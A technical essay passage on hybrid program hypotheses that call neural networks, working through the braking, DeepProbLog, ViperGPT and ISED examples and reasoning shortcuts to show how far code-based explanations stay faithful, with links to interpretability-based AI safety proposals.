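# Neural subroutines inside program hypotheses: how much of the prediction stays opaque

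## Theories written as programs, and what a neural call changes

A program hypothesis is a theory written as computer code. Running the code on a description of a situation produces the theory's prediction. The idea goes back at least to the 1960s, when Ray Solomonoff formalised inductive inference so that the best model of a set of observations is the shortest program that generates them. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) bases its preference for concise code on that result. In its method, a language model writes many Python programs, each a guess at the rule behind another agent's behaviour. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) applies a similar method to a benchmark of interactive puzzles. Its agent keeps its current hypothesis about the environment as a Python codebase, checks the code against earlier observations after every edit, and replaces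 special cases with simpler rules as evidence accumulates.

Both are world models, meaning anything an agent uses to predict the consequences of its actions. A language model can also serve as a world model by predicting the next state directly in a forward pass, a single run of computation through the network's weights. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for language-model agents, contrasts this with having the model write code that makes the prediction. Only the code-writing approach leaves a text that a person can inspect and run again.

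A program hypothesis is attractive as an explanation because it is faithful by construction, meaning that it describes the computation that actually produced the answer. When a language model gives an answer with reasons, the same generative process produces both, and the reasons can be fluent but unrelated to how the answer arose. *Moxia* (2026) raises this problem and describes a mathematical reasoning system designed to address it. Each routine that solves a problem logs its steps, and the layer that puts the explanation into words can access only that log, so it cannot add a step. A program hypothesis gives a more direct guarantee because the reader sees the same code that runs.

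A program can faithfully state a false theory. The guarantee of faithfulness also doesn't cover what happens before the code starts. In one *Moxia* example, a language model reads the question and supplies two numbers, and the routine does all the mathematics from there. If the model had supplied the wrong numbers, the routine would have correctly derived the answer to a different question.

### One line replaced

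Take a theory of whether a car will stop before it reaches an obstacle, with speed in metres per second and the gap to the obstacle in metres:

```
reaction = 1.5 * speed
braking  = speed**2 / 14
stops    = reaction + braking < gap
```

The first line calculates how far the car travels in the second and a half before the driver brakes. The second calculates the braking distance, using the textbook formula for a car that loses 7 metres per second of speed every second (14 is twice 7). The third adds the two distances and compares the sum with the gap. At 14 metres per second, about 50 kilometres an hour, the distances are 21 and 14 metres, so the car stops within a gap of 40 metres. At twice that speed, they are 42 and 56 metres, so the car can't stop within the same gap.

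A reader can work all this out without running the program, and can also work out cases nobody has tried. Doubling the speed always quadruples the braking distance, and the colour of the car never matters. To model an icy road, one would change the 14. The theory's faults are just as easy to see: it has no term for slope or worn tyres.

Now suppose that the formula predicts badly on real roads, and an engineer replaces the second line with a call to a neural network:

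```
braking  = net(speed, road_photo)
```

The result is a hybrid program, a program hypothesis with at least one neural part, and it may well predict better than the original. But the second line now calls a computation without showing how it works. A reader can no longer tell from the program whether braking distance still grows with the square of speed, or whether it grows at all beyond the speeds in the training data. The program also doesn't show which features of the photograph affect the number, such as the wet surface or the kind of trees that grow in rainy places. Nor does it show what to change for ice, or whether the number is a braking distance at all.

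Suppose that training supplied only the final verdicts, stopped or not, and that the drivers in the data react in one second rather than the one and a half the program assumes. At 14 metres per second, the true total is 14 metres of reaction distance plus 14 of braking, or 28 metres, but the program's first line contributes 21. To match the verdicts, the network has to return 7 for `braking`, half the true distance. Researchers call it a reasoning shortcut when a model reaches correct answers but has learned the wrong meaning for a quantity it uses to get them.

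The interface, meaning the declared inputs and outputs through which the explicit code and the neural part exchange data, is also less reassuring than it seems. A photograph of the road may show the obstacle even though the gap is not on the network's list of inputs.

We can still answer some questions by reading the program. Because of the third line, a larger braking distance can still only change the answer from yes to no. At 28 metres per second with a gap of 40 metres, the reaction distance alone is 42 metres, so the answer is no whatever the network returns, provided its output can't be negative. At 14 metres per second with the same gap, the answer depends on whether the network returns less than 19 metres.

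One can carry the replacement through to the end:

```
stops = model("Will the car stop in time?", speed, gap)
```

This is a valid program hypothesis. It runs, its text is exactly the code that runs, and its trace accurately records that it called a model and that the model returned "yes". But it explains no more than the answer alone would. Writing a hypothesis as a program is therefore not enough to explain its prediction, because faithfulness by construction covers only the explicit code, not the computation inside the model call.

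Claims about execution traces sometimes don't account for this limit. *Fact* (2024) trains image-and-text models on rationales taken from visual programs, which are code that chains operations on an image. It treats a trace that ends in the correct answer as a guarantee of faithful reasoning. The trace accurately records which operations ran and in what order, but as the braking example shows, a program can reach the correct verdict even when an intermediate number is wrong.

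*Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026) gives a real example of the empty program. Its system, the Neural Theorizer, represents a theory as a sequence of primitive operations that turn one observation into another, and its training objective takes the sequence's length into account. The theory has the form of a program, but its primitives are learned codes with no stated meaning. One network infers which code comes next, and another carries it out.

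### Where the network stands in proposals for safe AI

A neural network can write a theory without being part of it, and the theory can then be readable even though the network is opaque. *From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to translate English sentences into a probabilistic programming language, in which a program describes how chance events produce what we observe. Some statements in the code define the model, others condition it on evidence, and others specify a query, which an inference procedure then answers. If the language model mistranslates a sentence, the mistake is in the code, where a reader can find it.

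In *Code World Model* (2026), persistent code governs how a visual scene changes, and a learned video model then turns the code's state into pictures. In DeepProbLog, a logic language, the networks come first and set the probabilities of some statements.

The distinction matters for safety because some proposals for trustworthy AI depend on people being able to read the theories behind a prediction. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. Its world model generates causal theories and weights each by its fit to the data and its brevity, with every additional bit of length halving a theory's prior probability. Its inference machine answers questions by averaging over the theories according to their weights. Exact averaging would require a sum over exponentially many possibilities,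 so the inference machine is a neural network that approximates it. The paper compares this to Go, where the rules fit on a page but strong play requires a large network.

The theory that a user reads is thus different from the computation that answers the question. Bengio and colleagues expect the theories to be interpretable, since short causal explanations tend to be. They concede that the inference machine will sometimes make approximately correct predictions that are hard to interpret fully, much as a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water still anticipates its movement by an intuition she may be unable to put into words. They propose letting users ask for increasingly detailed explanations. That may help a good deal, but it doesn't guarantee that an explanation matches the computation behind the prediction, as faithfulness by construction would.

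The 2025 proposal also lets the generator specify a machine-learned predictor for some variable within a theory, but only as a last resort, since such a theory would be far from compact and would lose to a shorter one that fit equally well. This argument is sound, but it depends heavily on the fit being equal. A network with a million 16-bit parameters adds 16 million bits to a theory's length. If it saves one bit per observation compared with an explicit theory, it makes up for that length after 16 million observations, which is not many for video or sensor data. The argument also depends on counting the network's weights, because if a theory's length includes only its visible text, the one-line program above is close to the shortest theory available.

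A later version of the design keeps the split between programs and neural prediction in another form. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines each causal model as both a program that specifies mechanisms and a statement that those mechanisms hold. But users receive probabilities from a neural Predictor, either directly or by averaging over intermediate statements proposed by a second learned component, the Explainer. *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account from LawZero, the organisation developing the design, likens the Predictor to a network of theories that one can query. In its example, the query is whether it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05, from which a reader cannot recover a theory.

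When the Explainer is switched on, readers have more to inspect. The Predictor assigns a probability to each proposed statement, those probabilities feed into the final figure, and training penalises incoherent chains. This encourages the explanation to be faithful but does not make it identical to the computation. The 2026 paper acknowledges that internal representations that cannot be put into words might hold beliefs that are never expressed. It maintains that its safety bound does not require a full solution to this problem, because a dangerous Predictor would have to err in a coordinated way across many queries.

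Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, ask for more than readable theories. They want a quantitative guarantee, which a verifier derives from a world model and a mathematical specification of acceptable outcomes. They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the system's design |
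| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough credence to particular human-made models |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-generated, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models of real phenomena with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law |
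| 5 | None; the safety specification has to hold in every possible world |

On Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, probabilistic programs written by a language model could reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. The scale has no level for audited code that calls an unaudited network. This may just be an omission, because their separate scale for safety specifications has a level for top-level logic with uninterpreted neural components that connect human concepts to physical states. They also doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, which is one reason to expect hybrid programs in practice.

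It seems more sensible to assign a level to each prediction of a hybrid program than to the program as a whole. The paper lets a single system mix levels, for example with strong models of its sensors and weaker ones of the social world. In a hybrid program, however, one part can depend on another's output, as the third line of the braking program depends on what the second line returns. Even if experts audited the first and third lines completely, the prediction for 14 metres per second and a gap of 40 would still be Level 1. For 28 metres per second, no permitted output of the network can change the verdict, so auditing the explicit lines is enough.

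### The claim to be tested

The case for programs with neural parts comes mainly from neurosymbolic programming, which combines symbolic code with deep learning. Chaudhuri's *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* surveys methods that search for programs to fit data. It claims that these methods are more reliable, interpretable, verifiable and compositional than end-to-end deep learning, in which one network maps raw input to an answer. On this account, interpreting one of these programs means reading its code step by step and understanding what its primitives mean.

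The survey gives the example of a program that decides from tracking data whether two laboratory mice are engaged in a "sniff". It classifies them as sniffing if the distance between them is small or, failing that, if their accelerations differ little. Its accuracy is 0.87, compared with 0.89 for a recurrent neural network, which seems a small loss of accuracy for a rule that a biologist can dispute. The example is good evidence for explicit programs, but this program contains no neural part. Its inputs are measurements of distance and acceleration, and whatever extracted those from the video is outside its text. Chaudhuri extends the claim to programs that mix symbolic code with neural modules. For those programs, the second half of his account of interpretation is in doubt, because a network comes with no written meaning for the reader to understand. He concludes by calling for more precise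 evaluation of the benefits for interpretability and safety verification.

For hybrid programs, that evaluation has to answer the questions raised by the braking example. It must establish whether the neural output represents what its name describes, how much of the prediction depends on it, and whether it brings in information beyond what the name describes, as with the obstacle in the photograph. It must also establish whether anyone can bound the output, audit it against measurements, or replace the network with a formula that works as well. The answers depend first on how the program uses the neural output, because it may act on the network's single best guess or carry all of the network's probabilities through to the end of the calculation.

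## How a program with neural parts computes a prediction

A neural part can give the explicit code a single answer, such as "this digit is a 3", or a probability for every possible answer. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) uses the probabilities. It makes one addition to ProbLog, an older language for logic programs with uncertain facts. The calculation is easiest to follow by starting with ProbLog.

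### A sum over possible worlds

A ProbLog program consists of probabilistic facts and rules. This is a shortened version of an example that Manhaeve and colleagues use:

```
0.1::burglary.   0.2::earthquake.   0.5::hears_alarm(mary).
alarm :- burglary.
alarm :- earthquake.
calls(mary) :- alarm, hears_alarm(mary).
```

Each fact on the first line is true with the probability written in front of it, independently of the others. The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The alarm goes off if there is a burglary or an earthquake, and Mary calls if the alarm goes off and she hears it.

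A possible world makes each fact either true or false and includes everything that follows from the true facts under the rules. Three facts give eight worlds. The probability of a world is the product of the probabilities of its facts, using 1 − p for each false fact. For example, the world in which there is a burglary, there is no earthquake, and Mary would hear the alarm has probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04.

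A query is a statement whose probability we want, such as `calls(mary)`. Its probability is the sum over all the worlds in which it is true:

```
P(query) = sum of P(world) over every world where the query holds
```

Mary calls in three of the eight worlds. Those three have probabilities of 0.04 (burglary only), 0.09 (earthquake only) and 0.01 (both), so the probability that she calls is their sum, 0.14.

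Thirty facts would give more than a billion worlds, so ProbLog doesn't list the worlds. It keeps only the facts and rules relevant to the query, rewrites them as a logical formula, and compiles the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications that produces the same total.

ProbLog represents a choice with more than two outcomes as an annotated disjunction, a statement that lists the alternatives with their probabilities. For example, an earthquake might be absent (0.4), mild (0.4) or severe (0.2). DeepProbLog adds the neural annotated disjunction, in which a neural network supplies these probabilities. The network has to produce a probability for each item on a fixed list, so its last layer is usually a softmax, a function that turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Once the network has run, its outputs are used in place of handwritten probabilities, and the rest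 of the calculation is ordinary ProbLog. A logical statement that gets its probability this way is called a neural predicate.

### Adding two handwritten digits

The standard example takes two images of handwritten digits and predicts their sum. The whole program is two lines:

```
nn(digit_net, [Image], D, [0..9]) :: digit(Image, D).
addition(A, B, Sum) :- digit(A, M), digit(B, N), Sum is M + N.
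```

The first line makes `digit` a neural predicate: for any image, `digit_net` returns ten probabilities, one per digit. The second line states what addition is. Suppose that the network gives image A a probability of 0.9 of being a 3 and 0.1 of being an 8, and gives image B 0.8 for 5 and 0.2 for 6. Four worlds then have a probability above zero:

| Image A | Image B | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
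| 3 (0.9) | 5 (0.8) | 8 | 0.72 |
| 3 (0.9) | 6 (0.2) | 9 | 0.18 |
| 8 (0.1) | 5 (0.8) | 13 | 0.08 |
| 8 (0.1) | 6 (0.2) | 14 | 0.02 |

A program that used only the network's best guess for each image would also return 8, but its output would not include the 28% chance that the sum is something else.

In this example each sum comes from a single world. Usually several worlds share a sum, and then the most probable sum may not be the sum of the most probable digits. Suppose the network gives both images 0.4 for 1, 0.3 for 2 and 0.3 for 3. The most probable digits add up to 2, which has a probability of 0.16. But the worlds 1 + 3, 3 + 1 and 2 + 2 together give 4 a probability of 0.33, so the program's most probable sum is 4. A reader who sees only the top digit for each image can't reproduce that answer. The full explanation is a list of worlds with their weights, which is short for two digits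 but can have ten thousand entries for four.

### Learning digits from their sums

DeepProbLog can train the digit network without anyone labelling a digit. The training data are pairs of images, each with the correct sum. Training minimises −log P(correct sum), which is large when the program gives the correct sum a low probability. To adjust a weight θ inside the network, DeepProbLog applies the chain rule, where L is the loss, q is the query and p₁, p₂ and so on are the network's output probabilities:

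```
dL/dθ = dL/dP(q) × Σᵢ [ dP(q)/dpᵢ × dpᵢ/dθ ]
```

The circuit computes dP(q)/dpᵢ, the effect of each network output on the probability of the query. Backpropagation, the usual method for training networks, computes dpᵢ/dθ. Manhaeve and colleagues describe the logic and the network as black boxes to each other, because only the output probabilities and their derivatives pass between them.

Take the two images above, and suppose that the correct sum is 8. Digits that add up to 8 include 3 and 5, 2 and 6, and 8 and 0, so

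```
P(sum = 8) = P(A=3)·P(B=5) + P(A=2)·P(B=6) + P(A=8)·P(B=0) + ...
```

The derivative of the probability of the correct sum with respect to P(A=3) is P(B=5), or 0.8, and with respect to P(A=8) it is P(B=0), or 0. Raising the probability that A is a 3 therefore makes the correct sum more likely, while raising the probability that it is an 8 doesn't help. Because the softmax outputs must add up to 1, the training step increases the network's score for 3 and reduces its score for 8. The training data don't label image A as a 3, so that information comes from the addition rule combined with what the network already computes for image B.

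The signal is much weaker at the start. If an untrained network gives every digit a probability of 0.1, a sum of 8 produces the same derivative for every digit from 0 to 8 and rules out only 9. A sum of 0 is far more informative because only two zeros add up to it. Training works because many pairs with different sums constrain the same network.

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in an extended account of the language, compared this program with a convolutional network, a standard design for images, that mapped both images directly to one of the 19 possible sums. These were the accuracies on new pairs from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits:

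| Training pairs | DeepProbLog | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 97.20% | 93.46% |
| 3,000 | 92.18% | 78.32% |
| 300 | 67.19% | 23.64% |

The advantage is largest when data are scarce, although with 300 pairs DeepProbLog's accuracy had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points between runs. Because the program contains the addition rule, the network only has to learn to distinguish ten digits rather than a hundred combinations. When the trained digit network was reused in a program for adding two-digit numbers, it reached 93.36% accuracy without further training, compared with 95.16% for a network trained on that task.

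These scores measure the sums, though, and a network can sometimes reach correct sums with the wrong digits.

DeepProbLog can also learn numbers that belong to the explicit part of a program. In another experiment, the researchers replaced some of the training sums with random ones and added a rule for noisy labels with a learnable probability. With 80% of the labels randomised, this program reached 73.22% accuracy on clean test data, against 46.42% without the rule. It estimated the noisy fraction at 0.803. Unlike the weights in the digit network, this number can be understood directly, because the rule defines it as the probability that a label is noisy.

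### Programs that a language model writes

People write DeepProbLog programs by hand and use each one for many inputs. *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) uses Codex, an OpenAI language model trained on code, to write a new Python program for each question about an image or video. The prompt describes the functions the program can use and then gives the question. The description includes each function's name, its input and output types, an explanation in English and some examples of use, but not its code. The ordinary Python interpreter then runs the program.

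Many of the functions call pretrained networks. `find` uses the object detector GLIP to return the parts of an image that contain a named object. `simple_query` passes a basic question about an image to BLIP-2, a model for images and text, and `llm_query` passes a general knowledge question to the language model GPT-3. ViperGPT generates a program that calls these models and keeps them frozen, meaning that they get no further training for the task, whereas DeepProbLog trains a network to fit the program around it.

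In one example, a program must work out how many muffins each child in a photograph can have if they are shared fairly. It calls `find` for muffins and for children, counts eight and two, and divides to get four. A reader can check both counts against the photograph and doesn't need to check the division.

However, `find` returns a list of image patches rather than a probability for each possible count. If the detector had missed one muffin, the program would have divided seven by two, rounded down and returned three, with no sign that the count was uncertain. A DeepProbLog version would have kept the alternative count and its probability, if the network had assigned it one.

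In a video example, the question is what a boy did after dropping some sparklers. The program loops through the frames until BLIP-2 confirms that the boy is dropping them, then gets a caption for the next stage of the scene, "a child running with fire in his hands". It passes the caption, the question and the possible answers to GPT-3, which selects "pick it up". The explicit code finds the right moment in the video, but the inference that answers the question happens inside GPT-3. The caption doesn't mention picking anything up, and although the trace records both the caption and the choice, it can't show how GPT-3 got from one to the other.

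Surís and colleagues claim that their approach guarantees faithfulness by construction. As with the braking program, that guarantee stops at each model call.

They also tested how much the programs depended on each function. The datasets had no correct answers for the intermediate steps, so checking every intermediate output was impractical. Instead, they replaced one function at a time with an uninformative default, such as making `find` return the entire image, and measured how much performance fell. On a task of locating an object from a description, perception functions and ordinary Python operations were similarly important. This is evidence of how much the programs rely on a function, but it doesn't establish that the function computes what its name describes.

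### Training a network through a program that has no derivative

DeepProbLog can calculate how a network's output affects the answer because its circuits contain only additions and multiplications. An ordinary Python program may contain loops, lookups or a call to a commercial language model, and then there is no derivative to calculate. ViperGPT avoids this problem by not training its networks. *Data-Efficient Learning with Neural Programs* (Solko-Breslin, Choi and colleagues, 2024) introduces ISED (infer, sample, estimate, descend), a method that trains the networks in such programs and needs only the ability to run the program.

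One example is a small addition problem in which the digits can only be 0, 1 or 2. The correct digits are 1 and 2, but the training data include only their sum, 3.

1. *Infer.* The network returns probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for the first image being 0, 1 or 2, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 for the second.
2. *Sample.* ISED draws some pairs of digits from these probabilities, say (1, 2), (1, 0) and (2, 1), and runs the program on each. The outputs are 3, 1 and 3.
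3. *Estimate.* It treats the results as a small table of rules, such as "if the digits are 1 and 2, the sum is 3". Two sampled pairs give a sum of 3, so its estimated weight is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45. The weight for a sum of 1 is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12.
4. *Descend.* ISED rescales these weights, compares them with the correct answer and adjusts the network to reduce the error.

The derivative in the last step passes through the products of probabilities in step 3, not through the program. DeepProbLog would have assigned a probability of 0.13 to a sum of 1, because it would also have counted the pair (0, 1). It would have assigned probabilities of 0.02, 0.19 and 0.21 to sums of 0, 2 and 4, which have zero probability in this sample. ISED's estimate is therefore incomplete, but the samples tend to include the most likely combinations, which contribute most to the total.

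This makes some problems feasible that would take too long to calculate exactly. With a limit of ten seconds per test example, DeepProbLog timed out on sums of four digits, while ISED reached 94.10% accuracy. Sampling can also fail on larger problems. On sums of 16 digits, ISED reached only 8.13% even with 1,600 samples per training example, whereas another sampling method designed for large problems reached 83.52%.

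Since ISED needs only a program's outputs, the program can include a call to GPT-4. In one task, a network classifies the margin, shape and texture of a leaf from a photograph. The program puts these labels into a prompt, and GPT-4 names one of 11 species. ISED trained the network on photographs labelled only with the species, and the system identified 79.95% of the test images correctly. In a second task, a detector and a small trainable network list the objects in a room, and GPT-4 infers which of nine types of room it is. Accuracy was 68.59%, about 31 percentage points higher than that of a network that classified the photographs directly.

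Solko-Breslin and colleagues also wrote the plant program with a decision tree in place of GPT-4. A DebugML post in which ISED's developers explain the method gives a version of the tree as rules, one of which assigns leaves with a lobed margin to the oriental plane. Accuracy with the tree was 82.32%. This differs from the result with GPT-4 by fewer than three of the 110 test images, which is too little to conclude that the tree is more accurate. Using GPT-4 saved the work of writing the tree, but it made the second half of the program unreadable without any visible gain in accuracy.

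GPT-4 also affects what the network learns, even though GPT-4's weights stay fixed. Training rewards the network for outputting whatever words lead GPT-4 to the correct species, and a botanist might describe the leaf differently.

### Networks that read the raw input

How much a reader can learn from a hybrid program depends partly on where the neural part sits. Many of the networks described so far, including the digit network and the detector behind `find`, are perception leaves. If we draw a calculation as a tree with the answer at the root, a perception leaf is at the end of a branch and takes only raw input, such as an image.

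A reader can inspect the value that a perception leaf reports, compare it with the image and follow every later step. In DeepProbLog, the reader can also calculate exactly how much the answer depends on that value. If the probability that image A is a 3 fell from 0.9 to 0.8, and the probability that it is an 8 rose by the same amount, the probability of a sum of 8 would fall from 0.72 to 0.64. The reader cannot see how the network gets from the pixels to the value, and so cannot tell which change in the image would alter it.

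### Networks in the middle of a program

A neural part can also make a decision partway through a program. The 2018 DeepProbLog paper uses program sketches, which are programs with gaps for a network to fill. One is a sketch of bubble sort, which repeatedly compares neighbouring numbers in a list and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The sketch leaves out the decision whether to swap, and the network learns it from examples of unsorted and sorted lists. After training on lists of up to six numbers, the program sorted test lists of 8 and 64 numbers with 100% accuracy.

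A reader can prove, without examining the network, that the output always contains exactly the same numbers as the input, because the surrounding code can only keep a pair as it is or exchange it. A bad network could still put the numbers in the wrong order. The rule for when to exchange a pair stays hidden.

Sometimes a network's behaviour can be listed in full. In a sketch for adding long numbers, the network receives two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, and returns the digit to write down and the next carry. It has only 200 possible inputs, so anyone can run them all and record the outputs in a table. This would be impossible for a network that reads images.

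A sketch for arithmetic word problems is harder to examine because its networks take a sentence as input. They choose the order of the three numbers in the problem, the two operations to apply and whether to swap the operands between the operations. These choices allow at most 192 calculations. The trace records which one the program carried out, but not which words in the sentence led to that choice. The call to GPT-3 at the end of the video program has the same problem to a greater degree, because GPT-3 receives free text and makes the inference itself.

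The input to a network in the middle of a program therefore matters at least as much as the network's position. We can test the network completely if it takes a short list of discrete inputs, but not if it takes free text, even when the interface declares only a single string.

### Networks that correct a formula

A third arrangement keeps an explicit formula and adds a learned correction to it. In the braking program from the previous section, this would mean:

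```
braking  = speed**2 / 14 + net(speed, road_photo)
```

The reader can again see the theory that braking distance grows with the square of speed, as well as how much the network corrects the formula in each prediction. If the formula gives 14 metres and the correction is half a metre, the formula accounts for most of the prediction, but the reader still cannot see the reasons for the correction.

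A small correction from the network can still change the prediction when the formula's total is close to the size of the gap. Suppose the code limits the correction to 3 metres in either direction and the gap is 40 metres. At 14 metres per second, the formula gives a total stopping distance of 35 metres, so the program predicts that the car will stop in time whatever the network returns. At 28 metres per second, the total is 98 metres, so the program predicts that the car won't stop in time, again whatever the network returns. At 15 metres per second, the total is about 38.6 metres, and the network can change the prediction by pushing the total past 40.

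Without such a limit, the visible formula may reveal very little about the prediction. A network that returned `20 - speed**2 / 14` would cancel the formula, and the program would predict a braking distance of 20 metres at every speed. Whether the formula still shapes the prediction depends on how training splits the prediction between the two terms.

### Networks that carry out the program

In the remaining arrangement, a network replaces the interpreter, the software that carries out each instruction. The program is still visible as a sequence of symbols, but the network learns the meaning of every symbol.

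The Neural Theorizer, the system from *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, converts a picture from before a change into a latent state, a list of numbers that represents the picture. It then adds learned codes one at a time, and a transition network applies each code to produce a new state. The system stops when the state is close enough to the target picture from after the change.

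Besides the sequence of codes, readers can inspect every intermediate state, because the system can turn each one back into a picture. They might see an image become brighter and then lose a region to a mask. They can also force the system to use a different code and observe the result. By trying one code on many pictures, they can form a hypothesis about what it does, but that hypothesis rests on experiments with a network rather than on a definition. Python's multiplication sign works for any two numbers, while a learned code for "multiply by five" works only where the transition network gets it right. The paper includes the caveat that the learned primitives may not match human concepts or real causes.

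The experiments give some evidence that the codes represent general operations. The researchers inferred a program from one pair of observations and ran it on a new starting point to which the same hidden change applied. In a grid world where an object moves up, down, left or right, the Neural Theorizer scored 0.933 out of 1 on combinations of moves absent from its training, which covered only a third of the possible combinations. A comparison model that stored the whole program as one continuous vector scored 0.975 at reproducing its own examples from familiar combinations, but 0.001 when applied to new starting points. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the vector had stored information about the target picture instead of a reusable rule. A program may therefore reproduce the observation it was inferred from only because it contains the answer.

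Results were weaker on arithmetic, where the hidden operations multiply a number by 2, 3, 5 or 7. On programs longer than those in training, the system's first choice of codes worked on a new number in less than 4% of cases. Sampling 1,024 candidate programs and taking the most consistently supported one raised this to 52–71%. The researchers conclude that the system had learned the operations but often failed to select the right sequence.

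*Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, the Neural Language Interpreter. One network reads several input-output examples and proposes a program written in a vocabulary of learned tokens. Another network applies the tokens one at a time. In one test, the hidden program shifted a sequence to the left by one to five places. The system came to use token 231 to shift by one place and token 476 to shift by two. For a shift of eight places, longer than any in training, it produced four copies of token 231 and two of token 476, which add up to the correct shift.

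This is about as readable as a learned language could be, and it suggests that learned primitives are sometimes easy to name. But the operations were very simple. The language has no conditional branches, and its tokens can't take parameters, so it can't express "shift by k" as a single instruction.

The program a reader sees can also differ from the one the interpreter runs. The system's first proposals failed on all of the longer shifts. It reached 99% accuracy only after a search that treated each position in the program as a weighted mixture of tokens and adjusted the weights to fit the examples. The search gradually pushes each mixture towards a single token, but Macfarlane and colleagues run the final mixture without rounding it, because rounding could change the result. If a position had a weight of 0.95 on token 231 and 0.05 on token 476, a reader would see token 231 while the interpreter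 received a blend of both.

The text is then only an approximation of the program that ran. Even the braking program that consisted of a single call to a model didn't have this fault, since the computer executed its one line exactly as written. A simple check would be to round every mixture to its strongest token, run the program again and compare the outputs. If they matched, the token sequence would be enough to reproduce the prediction on those inputs, although the meaning of each token would still depend on the network that executes it.

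## Theory: whether the rules fix what the neural outputs mean

The neural outputs in a hybrid program have readable names, such as `braking` or `digit`. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, John Wentworth argues that names like these play no part in a model's calculations. His example is a small causal model in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The season affects how often it rains and how often someone runs the sprinkler, either of which can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. Every calculation would stay the same if random strings replaced "rain" and "sprinkler", even though these words make the model seem easy to understand. The same equations could describe how the season affects exercise and the temperature of a bedroom, how those affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's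 work.

Wentworth holds that interpreting a model means connecting its internal parts to things in the world, which a label doesn't do. To find out whether a node labelled "tree" responds to trees, we would have to test it just as we would test an unlabelled neuron. He adds that we could even call deep learning's lead lucky, because nobody mistakes an unlabelled neuron for something they understand.

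His argument applies more strongly to some lines of a program than to others. Suppose we rename `braking` to `q7` in the braking program. The original line becomes `q7 = speed**2 / 14`, and a reader who knows some mechanics can still recognise a braking distance, because the formula defines `q7` in terms of something measured. The hybrid version becomes `q7 = net(speed, road_photo)`, and the only clue left is that the next line adds `q7` to the reaction distance.

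Programs that call pretrained models are a partial exception. When code written by ViperGPT calls `find` with the word "muffin", the detector takes the word as input. Replacing it with a random string would therefore change the result, but the word doesn't guarantee that the detector finds muffins.

Several commenters thought the post went too far. One argued that structure is valuable even without labels, because it limits what a system can compute. A Bayes net, the kind of model in the sprinkler example, produces its answers through a known inference procedure, whereas a neural network can carry out almost any computation. A reply gave the hypothetical example of researchers discovering that a neural network was performing Bayesian inference on some enormous Bayes net. That would be great progress, even if they couldn't interpret the net's nodes. Anyone who uses a Bayes net directly already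 has that knowledge.

Another commenter argued that interpretability depends on the number of unlabelled parts. If a probabilistic program solves a problem with five such parts and a neural network needs 5,000, the program is clearly easier to interpret. If the program needs a trillion and the network a quadrillion, neither is interpretable. The commenter gwern proposed that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful. Someone else offered the Unity game engine, Pixar's rendering software RenderMan and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz as counterexamples, saying that all three are large, useful models that people can read.

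The reply was that a model of the whole world might be a billion times more complicated than the programs researchers now learn from data. It would have to include the usual colour of tyres, the etiquette of wearing white, and when to try a particular inequality in a mathematics problem. Nobody knows how to label all of that in English automatically. On this view, a learned program would still be easier to interpret than a neural network, but perhaps not easy enough.

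The game engine example doesn't resolve this worry, because its programmers decided what each part would mean before they wrote it. Another commenter pointed out that people don't make this decision in deep learning, because the network learns. In a hybrid program, a person may choose the name and write the rules, but training determines what the network computes. The name can then be right only if the rules and the training data leave no other meaning that would work. Mathematics can settle whether they do, unlike the argument about labels in general.

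### What counts as a shortcut

The main theory comes from work on neurosymbolic predictors, such as DeepProbLog programs. These are hybrid programs that use a network to predict concepts and fixed rules to derive an answer from them. A concept is a named intermediate quantity, such as "digit is 3", and its grounding is the link between that name and whatever triggers it in the world. The reasoning shortcut in the braking example was a wrong grounding that still produced correct answers.

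In an overview of the theory, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use a self-driving car as their main example:

```
stop = pedestrian or red_light
```

A network reports `pedestrian` and `red_light` from a camera image, and the program stops the car if either is true. The training labels record only whether the car should stop. Suppose the network swaps the two concepts, so that a pedestrian triggers `red_light` and a red light triggers `pedestrian`. Every decision is still correct, but when someone crosses the road, the program gives a red light as the reason for stopping. If engineers reused the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could fail to stop for a pedestrian. A formal proof about `pedestrian` would also be wrong about pedestrians, because the network triggers that concept for red lights.

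For the formal definition, let g be the true concepts in an image and let β be the rules. The remapping α(g) is the network's average output over all images whose true concepts are g. It is a reasoning shortcut if it meets three conditions:

```
1. α(g) differs from g for at least one g
2. some network of the kind in use can produce α
3. β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in the training data
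```

The definition assumes that the rules are correct. It covers wrong groundings but not leakage, where a neural output carries information beyond its named concept.

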